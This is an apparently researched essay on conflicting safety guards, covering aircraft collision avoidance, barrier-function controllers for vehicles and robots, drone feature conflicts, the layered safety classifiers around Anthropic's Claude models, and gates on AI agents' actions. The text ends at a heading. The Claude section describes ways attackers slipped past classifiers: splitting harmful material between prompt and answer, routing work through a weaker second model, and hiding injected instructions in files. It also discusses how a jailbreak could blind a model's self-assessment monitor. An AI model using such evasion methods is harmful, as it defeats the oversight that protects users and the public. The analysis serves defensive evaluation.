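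Giving one system priority also makes everyone depend on it. If TCAS receives a wrong altitude, a crew that always obeys it may turn a safe situation into a dangerous one, and a controller who sees the mistake no longer has the authority to correct it. The controller must also know when that authority has lapsed. Eurocontrol told pilots to report a TCAS maneuver as soon as possible. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew did report theirs, but the controller was at his other screen.

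The rule also works best when both commands concern the same hazard. The controller's and TCAS's commands were both meant to keep the Tupolev away from the Boeing, so the crew could safely have ignored either one, provided the Boeing's crew ignored the same one. If the controller had ordered the descent to avoid a third aircraft above, obeying TCAS would have left that danger in place. Pritchett and Hansman faced a simpler version of this problem near the runway, where they had to stop their simulated TCAS from commanding a descent into the ground. They added the ground to the TCAS logic as a second hazard, so that the system would select a maneuver that avoided both. This is better than ranking the two hazards, but it works only when such a maneuver exists, and some vehicle controllers have constraints that no single action can satisfy.

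## Vehicle and robot safety controllers that cannot all be obeyed

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead and a loaded truck following 20 m behind at the same speed. One safety controller monitors the road ahead. It requires braking of at least 5 m/s², because anything less will not stop the car within 40 m. A second controller monitors the truck, which takes a second to react and can brake at no more than 3 m/s². It limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², because the truck would otherwise hit the car. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it can meet either requirement alone, but not both.

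At Überlingen, the two aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same source of instructions. The car, however, can avoid a collision only if it can steer around the obstacle.

### Barrier functions and the shared command

Engineers often write guards like these as control barrier functions. A barrier function h assigns each state of the vehicle a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe. For the guard that monitors the road ahead, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed for an emergency stop. If the obstacle is 40 m away and full braking from 20 m/s takes 25 m, h is 15 m.

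The guard then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive constant α. The limit lets h fall quickly when h is large, slowly when h is small, and not at all when h reaches zero. A vehicle that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, provided it can always obey the limit. With an α of 0.5 per second, h may fall at no more than 7.5 m/s in the example. Without braking, h would fall at 20 m/s. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 2.5 m/s, so the guard requires 5 m/s² of braking.

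Several guards enter one optimization, which the controller solves again at every step. It looks for the command u that is closest to the intended command u₀:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dhₖ/dt ≥ −αₖhₖ for every guard k, with u within the limits of the brakes or motors

If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and only the guard for the road ahead applies, the answer is to brake at 5 m/s². If the guard for the truck applies too, no answer satisfies both, and engineers call the problem infeasible. A solver can also take too long to detect this. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents a solver for robot control, reports that an established solver could take 93 milliseconds or more to detect infeasibility, when the robot's controller had one millisecond per step. The robot would go more than 90 steps without a valid new command.

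### Two safe sets with an unsafe overlap

The conflict in the car begins well before the optimization fails. At 60 m from the obstacle, the guard for the road ahead requires braking at only 1 m/s², and the guard for the truck allows up to 3 m/s². The optimization still has many solutions, but the car can no longer stop in time within the truck guard's limit, because stopping from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 67 m.

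The guard for the road ahead treats any distance above 25 m as safe at this speed, which is correct if the car may brake fully. The guard for the truck is also correct, since the car can always brake gently. Each guard's set of safe states is what control engineers call a viability domain, a set that a system can stay in forever. The overlap of two viability domains need not be a viability domain. Here the overlap includes every distance from 25 to 67 m, and from any of those distances the car must eventually leave one set or the other.

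The same thing can happen with two guards of the same kind. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle heading into the corner between two walls. Suppose the walls meet at a right angle, and the vehicle moves at 1 m/s straight towards the corner and can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and 1 m/s² sideways. It can avoid the left wall by braking and swerving right, or the right wall by braking and swerving left, from as little as 0.25 m away from the corner. To avoid both, it can only brake, which takes 0.5 m. Between 0.25 and 0.5 m from the corner, it can therefore avoid either wall but not both.

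### Making guards compatible in advance

The conflict in the corner comes from limited actuation. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, proved that upper and lower limits on several quantities never conflict if the system has an independent control for each quantity. They also derived a formula for the resulting command, so the designer doesn't need to run a computationally demanding check in advance. But the proof assumes that the actuators can deliver any force. The vehicle in the corner meets the proof's other conditions, and it could always stop in time if its acceleration were unlimited. The car lacks an independent control for each quantity, because it has two gaps to protect and only one brake.

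Breeden and Panagou do take actuator limits into account. Their first remedy is to design each guard as if the actuators were weaker than they are, which leaves some capacity for the other guards. For the vehicle in the corner, the designer would assume that forward and sideways acceleration together never exceed 0.83 m/s². Each guard then makes the vehicle start slowing at 0.60 m instead of 0.25 m, so both guards can always be satisfied. However, the vehicle must also keep this larger distance from a single wall, where no conflict is possible.

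This guarantee requires that the guards do not interfere, meaning a push that helps one never works against another. Walls satisfy this condition only if they meet at a right angle or wider. For guards that do interfere, Breeden and Panagou offer an algorithm that searches for states where the guards conflict and adds a new guard to keep the system out of them. It repeats this until no conflicts remain or no safe states are left.

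One test of the algorithm used a rotating body carrying an instrument that must not point in either of two directions. The algorithm found two clusters of states where the guards conflict and added a guard for each. The calculation took 1,052 seconds, or 0.30 seconds with sampling ten times coarser, but coarse sampling can miss conflicts unless the designer leaves larger safety margins. Either time is acceptable for a calculation that the designer runs once.

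Designers can also test guards they already have. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, check a grid of states and refine it where necessary. The number of states makes this difficult. A vehicle moving in a plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, so a grid with 100 values of each has 100 million points.

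Guards that are compatible at two states can conflict at a state between them, so checking only a few states is unsafe. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives a small example with one state variable and one control. Its two guards are compatible when the state is 0 and when it is 3, but at 1.5 one guard allows a command of at most 1.36 and the other requires at least 1.5.

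Mousavi and colleagues then prove conditions under which checking the corner points covers the whole region between them. The simplest case is a linear model in which the control has the same effect in every state, as in common models of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. If every corner point there has a valid command, a weighted average of those commands is valid at any point between them. Other systems need another test, usually one small optimization before the system starts operating.

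In one example, three heated rooms each had to stay between 25 and 30 °C, which gives six guards. A single optimization showed that opening every heater valve to 78% satisfied all six throughout that range. In simulations from ten random starting points, temperatures eventually left the range every time under the ordinary controller and never under the controller with guards. The tests can confirm that guards are compatible but can't rule it out, so if a system fails all of them, the designer has to use a slower method.

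Sometimes conflicts are very rare. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that a drone's two guards can conflict only if the combined obstacle lies exactly along the line of the drone's thrust. These states have zero volume, like a line in a room, and the drone can leave them at once, though it has to relax one of the limits while there. Close to that line, tilting the drone barely changes its distance from the obstacle, so it might still need more tilt than its motors can provide.

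### Acting one step early

A system can also watch for an approaching conflict while it runs. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how much room the guards leave for a command that satisfies them all. They score each possible command by its smallest surplus over any guard's requirement, and the margin is the highest score that any command achieves. In the car example, the best command is 4 m/s², which falls short of each requirement by 1 m/s², so the margin is −1 m/s².

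The current margin gives little warning. In one simulation, a drone had to stay within 500 m of two fixed stations while flying away from both at about 20 m/s. Under the ordinary controller's command, the margin fell from 12.0 to −0.19 m/s² in half a second, although each guard alone could still be satisfied. Yang and He therefore predict the margin one step ahead for nine candidate commands. Of the commands that keep the margin above a threshold, they choose the one closest to the intended command. If none does, they choose the one with the largest margin. In the simulation, this left a margin of 1.46 m/s² after the same half-second.

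They also simulated four drones forming a communication chain from the shore to a ship. Linked drones had to stay within 850 m of each other, and all drones had to stay at least 10 m apart. With the ship 1,097 m offshore, the controllers with and without prediction both completed all 20 runs, and the prediction never changed a command. With the ship at 1,219 m, the predictive controller completed all 20 runs and the ordinary one completed none. The ordinary controller ran out of valid commands after about 32 seconds. The predictive controller had begun to intervene one to two seconds before that point.

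The 20-to-0 result is limited evidence because the starting positions differed by at most two meters in each direction, which made the 20 runs nearly identical. The ordinary controller also had no fallback. When it failed, the longest link was only about 830 m, and a rule for briefly relaxing one limit might have let it complete the task. The simulations had no wind or other disturbances, and looking one step ahead does not guarantee that a conflict two steps ahead can be avoided. The result does show that intervening early can keep a physically possible task from failing, though it took repeated corrections. In each run with the more distant ship, the predictive controller intervened 30 to 35 times, mostly after the point at which the ordinary one had failed.

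### Choosing which limit to break

If the guards already conflict, the controller has to break at least one limit. The designer can set a fixed priority that determines which one to keep, or let the controller exceed some limits and add a penalty to the optimization for doing so. The table applies both methods to the car, along with a safe set computed in advance, and ignores the driver's intended braking.

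| Method | Braking | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to the road ahead | 5 m/s² from 40 m | The truck hits the car from behind |
| Priority to the truck | 3 m/s² from 40 m | The car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, then the truck hits the car |
| Equal penalties on the squared violations | 4 m/s² from 40 m | The car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, then the truck hits the car |
| Combined safe set verified in advance | 3 m/s² from 67 m | Both vehicles stop in time |

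Only the last method avoids a collision, but it requires the car to detect the obstacle from at least 67 m away. If a load falls onto the road 40 m ahead, the car is outside the verified set and needs one of the other methods. A system with advance verification therefore needs a rule for conflicts less often, but it still needs one.

The compromise of 4 m/s² satisfies neither guard. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that relaxing the limits guarantees that the optimization has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. Giving the guard for the road ahead nine times the weight would raise the braking to 4.8 m/s², and the car would still reach the obstacle at 4 m/s.

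The form of the penalty also affects how violations are distributed. Squared penalties penalize several small violations less than one large one, so they spread the violation across limits. Penalties proportional to the violation tend to confine it to one limit. In the example, they would give 5 m/s², the same as a fixed priority, if the road ahead had any extra weight. In a test by *ElastiQP*, a solver using squared penalties slightly violated 29 limits when only one was in conflict, whereas the methods with proportional penalties relaxed no more than necessary. A slight violation may be harmless for a comfort limit, but not for one that marks the edge of a collision.

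A more careful approach keeps the most important limit strict and relaxes the others in order of importance. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) tested two versions of this on a four-legged robot whose planned path crossed two overlapping danger areas. The first limit was to stay out of the area with heavy boxes, and the second, less important limit was to stay out of the area with a lighter box in the middle. The simpler version allowed the robot to violate the second limit at a penalty. The other version first computed what would satisfy the second limit alone, then kept as close to that as the first limit allowed. The robot reached the goal with both versions without entering the area with the heavy boxes, but it ran into the light box with the simpler version.

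The results depended heavily on the weights. If the weight on the second limit was too high, the robot strayed so far that it had trouble returning to its path. With more than two limits in one optimization, badly chosen weights can make the controller protect a minor limit at the expense of a more important one. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest solving a series of optimizations, one for each priority level, so that a lower level cannot undo a higher one. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also proposes nested optimizations, with safety first, because a single optimization can perform badly or become infeasible if its weights are wrong.

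In simulations of a robot arm working near people, *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) likewise found that ranking obstacles by importance confined violations to the less important ones. With an ordinary controller, the arm sometimes touched more important obstacles.

### Experiments with conflicting drone features

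Software engineers study the same problem under the name "feature interaction". A feature is a separately developed function, such as emergency braking or lane keeping, and two features interact badly if their commands conflict. In 2014 Bocovich and Atlee noted that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features. Four features can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 can form over a million. Developers can't write a special rule for each group, so they look for general rules.

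Gafford and colleagues (2020) proposed resolving a conflict between two commands by searching between them for the one that best satisfies both features. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, observe that this works only if both features issue the same kind of command, such as a direction and speed. For example, no command lies between landing a drone and flying it onward. Their method relaxes the requirements instead. For each feature, the developer states the normal requirement and the weakest acceptable one. When two features conflict, an optimization predicts the drone's movement and relaxes the requirements by the smallest total amount that makes them compatible.

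Chu and colleagues compared this method with fixed priority in a drone simulator. In the first case, a drone carrying an organ for transplant had one feature that kept it on schedule and another that made it land when the battery fell below 40%. The landing threshold could drop to 20%, but the delivery deadline was fixed. In the second case, based on an example from Gafford's team, one feature kept a surveillance drone inside a boundary and another kept it away from a drone chasing it. Each case had 25 random scenarios, and the researchers ran each scenario twice with each method.

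They scored each run by how far the drone exceeded or missed the original requirements, with negative scores for violations. Fixed priority gave the best average score for whichever feature it favored but led to a large violation of the other feature's requirement. The relaxation method gave a better combined score in both cases, although in the organ case it could relax only the landing requirement. In the surveillance case, the worst score for staying inside the boundary was −22.26 with relaxation and −46.26 with fixed priority.

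But even the score of −22.26 violated the weakest acceptable requirement. The drone had sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary, so no permitted relaxation existed. It had entered the unsafe overlap before the features conflicted, and a method that acts only after a conflict begins cannot correct that. The comparison also favors relaxation somewhat, because the score measures nearly the same thing that the optimization minimizes. If hitting the boundary destroys the drone, missing the requirement by half as much may be no improvement.

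The optimization took 0.28 seconds on average, within the drone software's half-second control cycle. A robot that needs a new command every millisecond would wait an average of 280 steps for each result. Chu and colleagues tested only pairs of features. Adding more features or modeling the surroundings in more detail could take longer. They recommend fixed priority for critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a small relaxation is unacceptable.

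The drawback of fixed priority is that the right order can depend on the situation. In the car example, avoiding the obstacle should come first if it is a concrete block, but avoiding the truck should come first if the obstacle is an empty cardboard box. *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions* addresses this by choosing between features according to a property that the whole vehicle should have, so the preferred feature can change from moment to moment. For the car, the property might be the lowest risk of injury, but the car would then have to estimate that risk correctly in a fraction of a second.

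Developers can also find and repair such conflicts before a vehicle goes on the road. *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020) describes software that did this for two industrial driving systems with four features, repairing the most severe failures first. It resolved the unwanted interactions in less than 16 hours, which is fast enough for development but too slow for resolving a conflict while the car is moving.

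## The safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude models

The safety classifiers around a chatbot rarely give conflicting commands, since most of them can only stop an answer. In a car, by contrast, one safety controller may command harder braking while another blocks it. False alarms and coverage gaps are bigger problems for the classifiers, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published measurements of both.

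A safety classifier is an AI system that scores a conversation for signs of a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. Developers also train the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, are the most worrying because someone planning an attack would need many answers.

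### Separate checks on prompts and answers

In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic ran two classifiers alongside a Claude model to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checked the user's prompt, the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and either could stop the exchange. Sharma's team trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

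Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a pair of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that participants in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about one extra refusal per 260 queries.

In later testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could divide or disguise harmful material so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless, and only a check of both together would reveal the harm. A stricter threshold on either classifier would do little to close this gap, because neither received enough of the exchange to recognize the danger.

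These attacks also make the chatbot's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive poor advice. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the wide range suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

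### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic's January 2026 redesign began by replacing the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the growing answer together after each batch of tokens (word fragments). This used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now checked every answer.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them. Each tester received eight questions about weapons and tried to develop one method to get detailed answers to all of them. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail found in answers from a model without safeguards. The table includes a later cascade design and the final system, which adds a probe.

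| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

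The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old pair, but it had only two, so the difference could be due to chance. If both designs were equally weak and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about one time in four. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is firmer evidence. Chance would produce a gap that large with the old pair less than one time in 20.

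However, the tests differed. The old pair guarded a different Claude model than the exchange classifier did. Testers of the last two designs also got practice questions and the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop, so the low counts are more impressive.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on all eight questions, against the old pair, and took an average of 27 hours to find them. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one against the cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a universal jailbreak is found therefore depends a good deal on who is looking.

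### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

The cascade was meant to reduce compute. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which takes roughly three times as much compute to run and decides whether to refuse. The cascade should therefore use about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange, a third for the small classifier plus a tenth for the larger one. The measured reduction compared with the single exchange classifier was greater, a factor of 5.4, but much of it came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated larger classifier would have reduced compute threefold even if it had checked every exchange.

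A false alarm from the small first-stage classifier uses some computing time, but the user never notices it. In the final system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. If the first stage had refused queries by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

The larger classifier cannot correct the small one's misses, because it never receives an exchange that the small one lets through. If the small classifier misses 2% of attacks and the larger one misses 5% of those it receives, 6.9% of attacks get through, and improving the larger classifier cannot bring that below 2%. It therefore makes sense to set the small classifier's threshold very low, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests.

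In 2025, OpenAI used an even less selective first stage, a fast classifier that only determined whether a conversation was about biology. It would flag every biology student, but these false alarms matter little if a more precise classifier makes the final decision.

### Using the model's own activations

The last step of the redesign was to replace the small classifier with a probe. When a language model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the larger one would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

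If one high score were enough to stop an answer, a probe that scores every token would have 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm in a 1,000-token answer. The developers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation, so that an isolated spike would not stop a harmless answer.

The researchers also changed how training penalizes mistakes. Each training exchange has a single label, even though a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared beginning. The new method gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless and much more to tokens it confidently scores as harmful. The probe then receives little penalty for giving the shared beginning a low score, but a large penalty for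 a confident false alarm. Averaging and reweighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, an external classifier, made by further training the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. If the probe gives a 90% probability of harm and the external classifier 20%, their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, and the combined score is 0.58, or a probability of 64%. Averaging lets a more confident score outweigh a less confident one, whereas voting would count one vote each way regardless of confidence.

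In a test on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, averaging the probe's scores with an external classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of two external classifiers helped much less, probably because their scores were more correlated with each other than the probe's were with the small external classifier's.

These correlations covered only attempted jailbreaks, so they suggest that the probe and the external classifier miss different attacks, but not that they raise false alarms on different harmless questions. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The developers also chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the weighted averages look slightly better than they are, though equal weights did nearly as well.

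### What the 0.05% refusal rate counts

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% below that of the original system. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any that were dangerous, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%.

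The 87% reduction compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma's team reported in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier alone or the cascade without a probe, so its main advantage is that it needs less computing. It uses 3.5% as much as the old pair of classifiers and adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

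The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous queries got through or how many refusals were correct. If one query in 10,000 were dangerous and the system caught them all, 20% of its refusals would be correct. With one in 100,000, the share would be 2%.

### Fable 5 and its fallbacks

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with classifiers for more subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Vetted organizations could use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

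A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Each false alarm therefore does less harm, and Anthropic accepted more of them. It said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That 5% is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 is a share of queries, so the hundredfold difference is not a like-for-like comparison. If flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 1% of sessions with 20 queries and 5% of sessions with 103. Fable's classifiers also covered more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately made them broader. A fair conversion would require the number of queries in a typical session and a measure of how flags cluster, and neither announcement gives these.

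Flags probably occur in clusters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, a conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. The same classifier may then fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Opus has its own safeguards, which may block the request a second time.

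Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after the launch, then restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Users soon complained that the model had become less capable, although the model itself was the same. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), recounts that BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, reran its tests and traced the change to a classifier that was "quietly handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8".

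Anthropic had promised at launch to inform users of every fallback, which is hard to reconcile with "quietly". But even with a notice on each affected answer, users can't tell from the notices alone that fallbacks have become more common. People who judge a system by its results may well blame the model for problems a guard caused.

### Deliberate blocks and mistakes

Some of Fable's false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company worked on a more precise classifier. Waiting for that classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

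Anthropic's rules covered clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could help make either a cure or a weapon, and a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Blocking a harmless question about a patient's lab results is a false alarm, but if the rules call for blocking nearly all biology, the classifier has worked as specified. More training on the same rules would make it block such questions more reliably.

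Dual-use requests are harder to handle. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A drug developer and an attacker could send the same request, so no classifier could tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic therefore verifies who is asking, through programs that give approved researchers fewer restrictions.

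On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on the new rules. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic changed the rules and the classifier together, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the drop came from permitting more uses and how much from making fewer mistakes. Anthropic does not give the absolute rate before or after the change. It says only that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, and gives no other information about misses.

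The cybersecurity classifiers improved with Fable 5.1 in September. Paddo quotes Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives. Part of this reduction again came from a change in policy, since the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for exploits and penetration testing still go to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing their scores also gives an unusually direct measure of how much false alarms reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. None of the listed fields is cybersecurity, so these interventions look like false alarms. The gap equals about three and a half tasks, or 8% of the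 Mythos score, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact loss is uncertain.

### When the fallback model is easier to attack

A malicious user can do less damage with Opus 4.8, which is why it is the fallback. But it is easier to mislead with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The user is innocent in such an attack, and the fallback leaves them less protected.

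Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with the fallbacks switched on. In one test, according to paddo, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from those requests rather than from the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

These counts exaggerate the difference between the models. The classifiers send the most suspicious requests to the fallback, so Fable may have answered mainly the easier ones. Anthropic's comparison of the whole system with Mythos 5.1 alone is better evidence. The system with fallbacks measured as slightly less aligned because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Designers of a guard that hands cases to another system need to test that system on the kinds of cases the guard will send it.

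Paddo also describes how an outside team, Trajectory Labs, tried to make Fable 5.1 write a working software exploit. Fable alone produced none in 6,500 requests over 74 hours, but the team obtained four by also using a second, weaker model. Classifiers that check one model's conversations can't check work done on another, which is a larger version of the old gap between prompt and answer.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

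In October 2026 Anthropic described another guard, which had been in use since June. After each answer, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then briefly reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, and gives a one-sentence reason (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The report takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and its computations are still in memory.

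On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been real misuse that only self-assessment caught. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

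A false alarm rate of 1% would be high for a guard that blocks answers, but self-assessment sends cases for review instead. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of the flags would be correct, and a million conversations would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would therefore depend heavily on the urgency scores. If those scores are poor, reviewers could face the same problem as the nurses who hear hundreds of alarms for each one that needs action.

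The main objection is that the guard and the model it checks are the same system. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer may also cause it to rate the answer as acceptable. In the terms used for pressure transmitters, the jailbreak would be a common cause of failure. A small external classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the same jailbreak may not work on it.

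Self-assessment has already detected some misuse, so the two failures do not always happen together. This is weaker evidence about attackers who know of the extra check and write their prompts to defeat it. The 78% is an average over all flagged conversations, and a separate figure for successful jailbreaks would be a more direct answer to O'Shei. Until that figure is available, keeping both kinds of guard, as he recommends, seems right.

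### Unpublished figures on overlap

By September 2026, Anthropic had extended Fable's classifiers to a fourth area, a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. It has not published the fallback rate for each area or the share of harmless requests that trigger more than one classifier. The closest information it has published is a statement on its help page that false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies that cybersecurity has the highest.

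Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out what each classifier contributes. A fallback rate of about 5% could come from three classifiers that each fire in 1.7% of sessions and never overlap, or from three that each fire in 5% and always fire together. In the second case, removing one classifier would change nothing. The effect of the August update is uncertain for the same reason. If biology alone caused half of the fallbacks in June, an 85% cut in those fallbacks would reduce a total of 5% to about 2.9%, but if it caused a fifth, the total would still be 4.2%.

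Outside tests of other stacks suggest that a stack's false alarm rate can differ greatly from estimates based on single filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their stack of seven safeguards refused many more harmless prompts than the separate results predicted. They could test each safeguard alone because they controlled the whole system. Outsiders can count Fable's fallbacks, but they cannot switch its classifiers off one at a time. Anthropic could show how their false alarms combine by running every classifier on the same sample of harmless conversations and publishing how often each combination fires.

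Even good figures on overlap would not cover failures in the software that runs the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of biology-related requests on platforms where contractors chat with Claude to provide feedback. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it also concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

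## Gates that check the actions of AI agents

The classifiers around Claude check conversations, but an AI agent also takes actions, such as ordering stock, deleting files or paying invoices. A gate is a guard that checks an action after the agent decides on it and before it is carried out. A company may want several gates for the same action, since an agent may have permission to place an order that the company can't afford. Some gates also correct the errors they find, and one gate's correction can invalidate another gate's approval.

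### An order that changes after its approval

In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) simulated a purchasing agent with three gates. The authority gate checks whether the agent may place the order and whether the order's value is below a cap. The budget gate predicts the order's cost and carbon emissions and compares them with the remaining budgets. The evidence gate checks the data behind the order, for example whether a price is out of date or contradicts another source. It can replace a bad unit cost with a value from a store of trusted records.

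One order had the wrong unit cost, which gave it a value of 98.96. This was below the cap of 111.88, so the authority gate approved it. The evidence gate then corrected the unit cost, which raised the order's value to 124.80. If each gate runs only once, on the order as the agent proposed it, the purchase goes ahead at 12.92 above the cap, even though both gates worked as specified.

Conversely, if the wrong unit cost is too high, the authority gate may block an order that the correction would have brought below the cap.

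In a run of 10,164 decisions, checking once let through 239 orders that exceeded their caps. The average over 30 runs with different random data was about 208. We can infer little about real purchasing from these counts, because Besanson deliberately set the cap between the wrong value and the corrected one.

### Correct, recompute and check again

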